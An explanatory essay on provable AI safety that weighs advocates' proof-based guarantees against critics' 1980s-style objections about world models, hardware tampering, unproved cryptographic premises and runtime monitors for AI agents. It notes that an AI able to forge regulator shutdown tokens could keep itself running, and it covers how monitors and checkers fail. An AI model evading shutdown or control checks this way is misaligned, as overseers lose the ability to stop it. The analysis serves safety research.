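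## The 1980s objections applied to provable AI safety

The main critics of these proposals accept that AI can find proofs, but they doubt that people can write down premises about the world that are both true and useful. This repeats the objections that Smith and Fetzer raised in the 1980s.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

In 2024 Andrew Dickson restated Smith's objection against both Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and the broader framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved how an engineered system will behave in the world. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to make sure that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. They did not prove that the craft would land, or that no transistor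 would break on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cited an analysis that attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50 per cent to 40.

Driverless cars were another example. Their makers have strong reasons to want a proof that a car will not crash, and they do use formal methods, but no car comes with such a proof, which is good evidence that the proofs are hard to get. If the obstacle were a shortage of people who can write proofs, AI would now be removing it. But Dickson thought the obstacle was the models, so AI's success in mathematics answers only part of the objection.

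Dickson's hardest case was Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines operate only with a proof of safety, which he took to mean predicting what a new virus would do inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. A simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google scientists had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

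Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, was just as blunt in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches the world, and that researchers would do better to ask directly what might go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be part of the work on AI safety, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

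Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 45. The braking proof used the same conservative modelling to cover every road above a chosen limit. This approach doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions, so Dickson's petabytes of data may be unnecessary.

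Ammann applied the same idea to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check each protein the virus can make against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could let the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a body. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. Ammann acknowledged that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

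This answers the claim that only a full simulation would do, but it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells". A virus that destroyed wheat would pass the test, and so might DNA that made bacteria produce a poison. Ammann's test could therefore give a sound proof of a narrower specification than the one people care about.

Omohundro's reply narrowed the specification further. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Their 2023 paper reads as more ambitious, since it describes AI designing programs that produce only molecules "provably safe for humans". A list is much easier to specify than safety, but the board must still judge which sequences are safe, and a proof about the machine can't correct a mistake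 in the list.

A conservative model can leave out detail, but not a whole kind of danger. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification. The designers of the radar at Thule would have failed this requirement without knowing it, because they hadn't thought of the moon. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the available models are all wrong in some basic way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, but notes that they remain hard to build.

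Ammann's other safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and transfers control to a cautious backup if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but added that anyone who believed in the guarantee wouldn't need it. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee" but not to the design, since it makes sense to keep checking any premises about the world that a proof depends on.

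Monitoring helps only if it detects the difference in time. The car in the braking example detects how slippery the road is by braking. If it first encounters ice 80 metres from an obstacle, it will crash even though its monitor correctly reports the error. A better design would test the brakes lightly beforehand, but its designers would have to think of ice to include that test.

### Which tasks each side thinks proofs can cover

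The two sides disagree less about particular tasks than their general statements suggest. Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances don't grow out of control. It also works better where people's actions average out than where one person's choice matters. That excludes chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation.

| Task | Advocates | Critics |
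|---|---|---|
| Removing exploitable bugs from software | Ammann and Omohundro see this as a major use | Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support it, but not as a substitute for other safety work |
| Running electricity grids and supply chains | Ammann thinks it suitable | Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful |
| Driving | Ammann counts it among current or near-future uses | Dickson expects fewer accidents, but guarantees only about approximate models |
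| Screening DNA | Omohundro would enforce an approved list, and Ammann would rule out entry into human cells | Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds think that proving a sequence harmless is far beyond present science |
| Preventing harmful conversation | Ammann thinks it unsuitable | Dickson agrees |

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that advocates talk about current or near-future AI in general when explaining why guarantees matter, but about closed and well-understood domains when explaining why they are feasible. Ammann had argued that many narrow applications could add up, since secure software for power stations and hospitals would leave a hostile AI, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do damage. This is a good reason to build such software, but the software would protect people from an AI system without proving anything about the system itself.

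### An adversary who looks for the false premise

Fetzer objected that a proof about a machine depends on physical premises that only experience can support. In the 1980s, the worry was usually that a part might break. Tegmark and Omohundro assume an opponent who will search for any false premise, which makes Fetzer's objection more serious.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that a device built to their plan would obey its rules because breaking them was "provably physically impossible". This would require solving problems they list as unsolved, including how to prove that a device will detect every physically possible attack. The device might carry sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its secret keys if any reading looked wrong. They recognised that an attacker could then disable the device by setting off the sensors on purpose. Someone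 could also make the sensors give false readings, for example by altering the picture from a camera.

One attack Tegmark and Omohundro discuss uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, which somebody secretly adds to a chip during manufacture. Each time the chip carries out a certain rare instruction, the capacitor gains a little charge, and when it is full it opens a way past the chip's security. A proof about the chip's logic gates would not cover the capacitor, because it isn't in the design. Tests would probably miss it too, unless they happened to run the instruction often enough. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect the factory and supply chain, and design chips so that such additions are easier to see.

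Dickson asked how a buyer could know that a machine on the bench was the one described in the proof. Its wires and transistors would have to match the design, with no defects or hidden extras, and checking that might mean taking the machine apart. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the machine. Ammann answered that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system, but agreed that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

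Omohundro replied more ambitiously to doubts about physics, arguing that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. The theory might fail at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so an attacker would need at least ten billion times as much energy in a single particle to exploit such a failure. Others in the exchange objected that nobody can use that theory to calculate how a chip behaves. Engineers use a different approximation for each job and take measurements to find out when it works.

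The history of Rowhammer supports the objectors. The attack breaks a simplified rule about memory that software proofs rely on, without breaking any law of physics. Even a complete theory of particles doesn't help if the proof uses a simplified version of it and an attacker finds where that version is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding such errors as an open problem.

Omohundro also pointed out that engineers follow rules when they build bridges, and the bridges rarely fall down. People could write the rules in Lean and require a proof that each new design follows them. One reply was that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still fell down. So a rule's good record among honest engineers is weak evidence of how it will perform against an adversary. Omohundro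 agreed that current engineering rules would not be enough, and said this was why he wanted proofs covering every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. Such a proof still depends on a correct description of that class.

### Whether a probability concedes Fetzer's point

Advocates often say that they don't promise certainty, and so openly concede Fetzer's main point. Ammann argued that complete confidence and a mere estimate are not the only options, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees as relative to a world model, and Fetzer accepted relative verification from the start.

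The limit still has some value despite the concession. Engineers can measure how often components fail and deduce how often a system built from them will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two components that back each other up. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the other, both will fail about once in a million uses.

An attacker would target the assumption that the two components fail independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody finds a trick that defeats both at once, the chance of a double failure is also about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the figure in the proof, and more reliable components would hardly change it. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a trick by counting past breakdowns, because it depends on the attacker's skill and effort. Probabilities suit wear and accidents much better than an intelligent opponent, so they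 are least reliable in the case that made Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs.

Participants in the same exchange also discussed a container ship that lost power and struck a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, killing six people. Omohundro thought better-verified systems could help prevent such accidents, and somebody asked what a proof that the ship would keep its power could look like. The calculation is impossible at the level of atoms and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, which assumes that power supplies never fail. Omohundro's reply, which Fetzer could have accepted in full, was that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but designers can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do, and make it harder for attackers to cause them.

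Some newer research states the limit as plainly as seL4's developers do. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves safety for a model of the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, not for the running code. It also excludes hardware faults, which it calls standard in formal verification.

### Premises that are mathematical but unproved

Besides the assumptions about the world and the machine that concerned Smith and Fetzer respectively, many security proofs depend on a mathematical premise that nobody has proved. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that most cryptography relies on problems that are easy to pose and hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403, but finding the two factors of 10,403 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplication is still quick, but the best published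 methods for ordinary computers would take far too long to find the factors. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists.

A typical security proof is therefore conditional. It shows that anybody who could break the system could also solve the hard problem, so the system is secure as long as the problem really is hard. If somebody finds a fast way to solve the problem, the proof remains valid but no longer gives any reason to trust the system.

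Provable AI safety needs this kind of premise in many places. Tegmark and Omohundro modeled their proofs about hardware on the theory of cryptography. They want devices to act on an order only after checking its digital signature, which shows that it came from the right person. In one of their designs, AI chips stop working unless they keep receiving fresh cryptographic tokens, so a regulator can shut a system down by withholding them. An AI that could forge the tokens could keep itself running. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can do what is provably impossible, but nobody has proved that forging a signature is impossible.

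By 2026 AI was finding weaknesses of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and had improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that public-key encryption, which protects messages and web browsing, rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break.

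On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses, which "have always existed", were in the underlying mathematics. The companies had told the US government and would not publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

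Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much easier the attacks had become. The size of the speedup matters because a faster attack can make the old premise false without putting users in danger. Suppose breaking a system was thought to take 2¹²⁸ steps, and somebody finds a method that takes 2¹⁰⁰. At a trillion steps a second, the new attack would still take about 40 billion years. If the method took 2⁶⁰ steps, the attack would take 13 days, and users would be in danger.

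Like the binary search bug, this error was about abstract objects. Nothing physical failed, and no model of the world was wrong. But a programmer could have found the binary search bug by writing down the right rules for integers, whereas no one knows how to prove that these problems are hard. Fetzer thought that conclusive proof was possible for abstract objects but not for physical ones. The claim that these problems are hard is about abstract objects, yet people have had to rely on experience for it too.

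The companies described that experience when they wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is close to how De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought mathematicians come to believe theorems. Goldwasser (2026) also argues, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that such testing strengthens the field. However, decades of failure by human experts poorly predicted what AI would find. The new standards have survived attacks by people and present AI models, but this does not prove that they will survive the next generation of models.

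A proof that seL4 keeps one program from altering another's data doesn't rely on the premise that some problem is hard to solve, and neither does the braking proof. When a system does depend on such a premise, its designers can list it and make the algorithm easy to replace, which is simpler in software than in a chip that checks signatures with fixed circuits. A few encryption methods need no unproved premise, but the best known requires a secret key as long as the message, which makes it impractical for most uses.

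AI can also make it easier to check a claimed attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours. The AES result was subtler because it only made an attack faster. A Lean proof can help with a result like that, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states the intended claim.

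### Trained networks and the missing specification

Programmers could at least say what each part of the programs in the 1980s dispute was for. The division program was written to find a quotient and a remainder, and its programmer could state that goal as a formula. Engineers instead train a neural network on examples, often because nobody can write the formula. *The Singapore Consensus* illustrates the difference with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how she recognises her mother's face.

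Hatfield-Dodds added that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof cannot safely simplify the problem by treating the weights as ordinary real numbers. With the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because rounding drops the 1 when the computer adds it to −10²⁰. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would treat the two results as equal. Bentley made a similar mistake about integers in his proof.

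Advocates mostly accept this objection. Omohundro agreed that verifying today's large language models directly is unlikely to be practical, although researchers have proved useful limits on the outputs of simpler networks. He and Ammann would leave the network unverified and check what it proposes to do, as the gatekeeper does. That answers the objection about weights, but the checker still needs a specification of which actions are safe.

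People could ask AI to write the specification from an ordinary description. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. A proof based on a wrong translation would give false assurance. Smith's factoring program had the same problem, though a person wrote its specification, and its author could notice that 1 and 14 was a silly answer. Readers may not notice such errors when AI produces specifications hundreds of pages long.

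The survey also found that monitoring an agent while it runs was the most mature approach and the only one in commercial use, but its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent might cancel a traveller's flight, which the rules allow, and then be blocked from booking another because the fare is above a limit. This would leave the traveller without a flight even though the checker applied the rules correctly at each step.

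"Harm" is even harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, though they cite theories of both. Ammann would do without a general definition and instead specify which states the system must avoid in each application. For example, an electricity grid must keep its voltage within limits that engineers already know.

Proof works best when the danger is to the system itself. One participant in the exchange with Omohundro argued that proving a program resists attack requires knowledge of that program, but proving it will never damage anything else requires knowledge of everything else, including bugs that nobody has found. For example, a series of ordinary requests might crash a distant old database. The proof checker could forbid the program to contact other computers, but then the program would be useless for most of the jobs people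 want AI to do.

Separate results in logic show that no sound verifier can settle every case, even with perfect models. Examples include *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) and Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

### When the system changes what the model describes

An AI system may change its environment by acting on it. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that designers should assume this will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before.

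Ammann's conditions for a suitable field depend on this not happening too quickly. Suppose an electricity grid serves 10,000 electric cars, each of which draws 7 kilowatts while charging. If owners plug them in at unrelated times, and about a tenth are charging at any moment, they need roughly 7 megawatts. This total is predictable even though each owner's charging times are not. An AI controller, trying to use spare power at night, then announces that electricity will be cheaper for an hour at two in the morning. If every owner sets a timer for that hour, demand rises to 70 megawatts. The model was accurate until the controller acted on it, because the announcement led owners who had been choosing their charging times independently to choose the same one.

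The designers could have allowed for this by assuming that all the cars might charge at once, or by including the effect of prices in the model. To do so, they would have needed to recognize that the controller's own messages were part of its environment. *Epistemic Traps* argues that the framework has no protection against this kind of failure in general, because it verifies one policy against one model and doesn't guarantee where repeated interaction between an AI system and its environment will lead.

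Renewing the certificate often would help. Ammann argued that even short-lived guarantees would be valuable, and the checker in the braking example only needs to look far enough ahead to confirm that the backup can still take over. But this approach requires a backup that also works in the new situation. A car can stop, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system that a country's banks or hospitals had come to depend on.

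### What each side would count as success

Dickson's standard is a strong guarantee about what a physical system does in use. Dickson thought a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser will never make a dangerous pathogen would be much more interesting than an estimate of how often it would, even an estimate as low as 1 per cent. Provably bug-free code would be welcome but would not meet the standard, since Perseverance's engineers had already used proof for that purpose.

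Hatfield-Dodds wanted a working demonstration instead of more papers, and was willing to lose a bet over it. The safety property would have to matter, and the model would have to be conservative without forbidding everything useful.

Ammann would accept less certainty. A useful grid controller, with a limit on its probability of failure and assumptions that outsiders could audit, would support Ammann's case that the approach deserves serious investment. Dickson could still call that limit an estimate, so a successful project would not settle all of their disagreement.

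Omohundro's examples are more modest than the title of the 2023 paper, which calls provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. He wants people to be able to use an answer from an AI they don't trust safely, by checking the proof that comes with it. Mathematicians did this with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but its short statement doesn't refer to the physical world.

A DNA synthesiser that made only sequences on an approved list would be a harder test. Its makers could publish every assumption and invite outsiders to attack the software, the sensors and the casing. If none of the attacks succeeded, Omohundro would have the kind of device he described. Dickson would presumably still ask whether the next machine from the factory matched the design, and whether every sequence on the list was safe.
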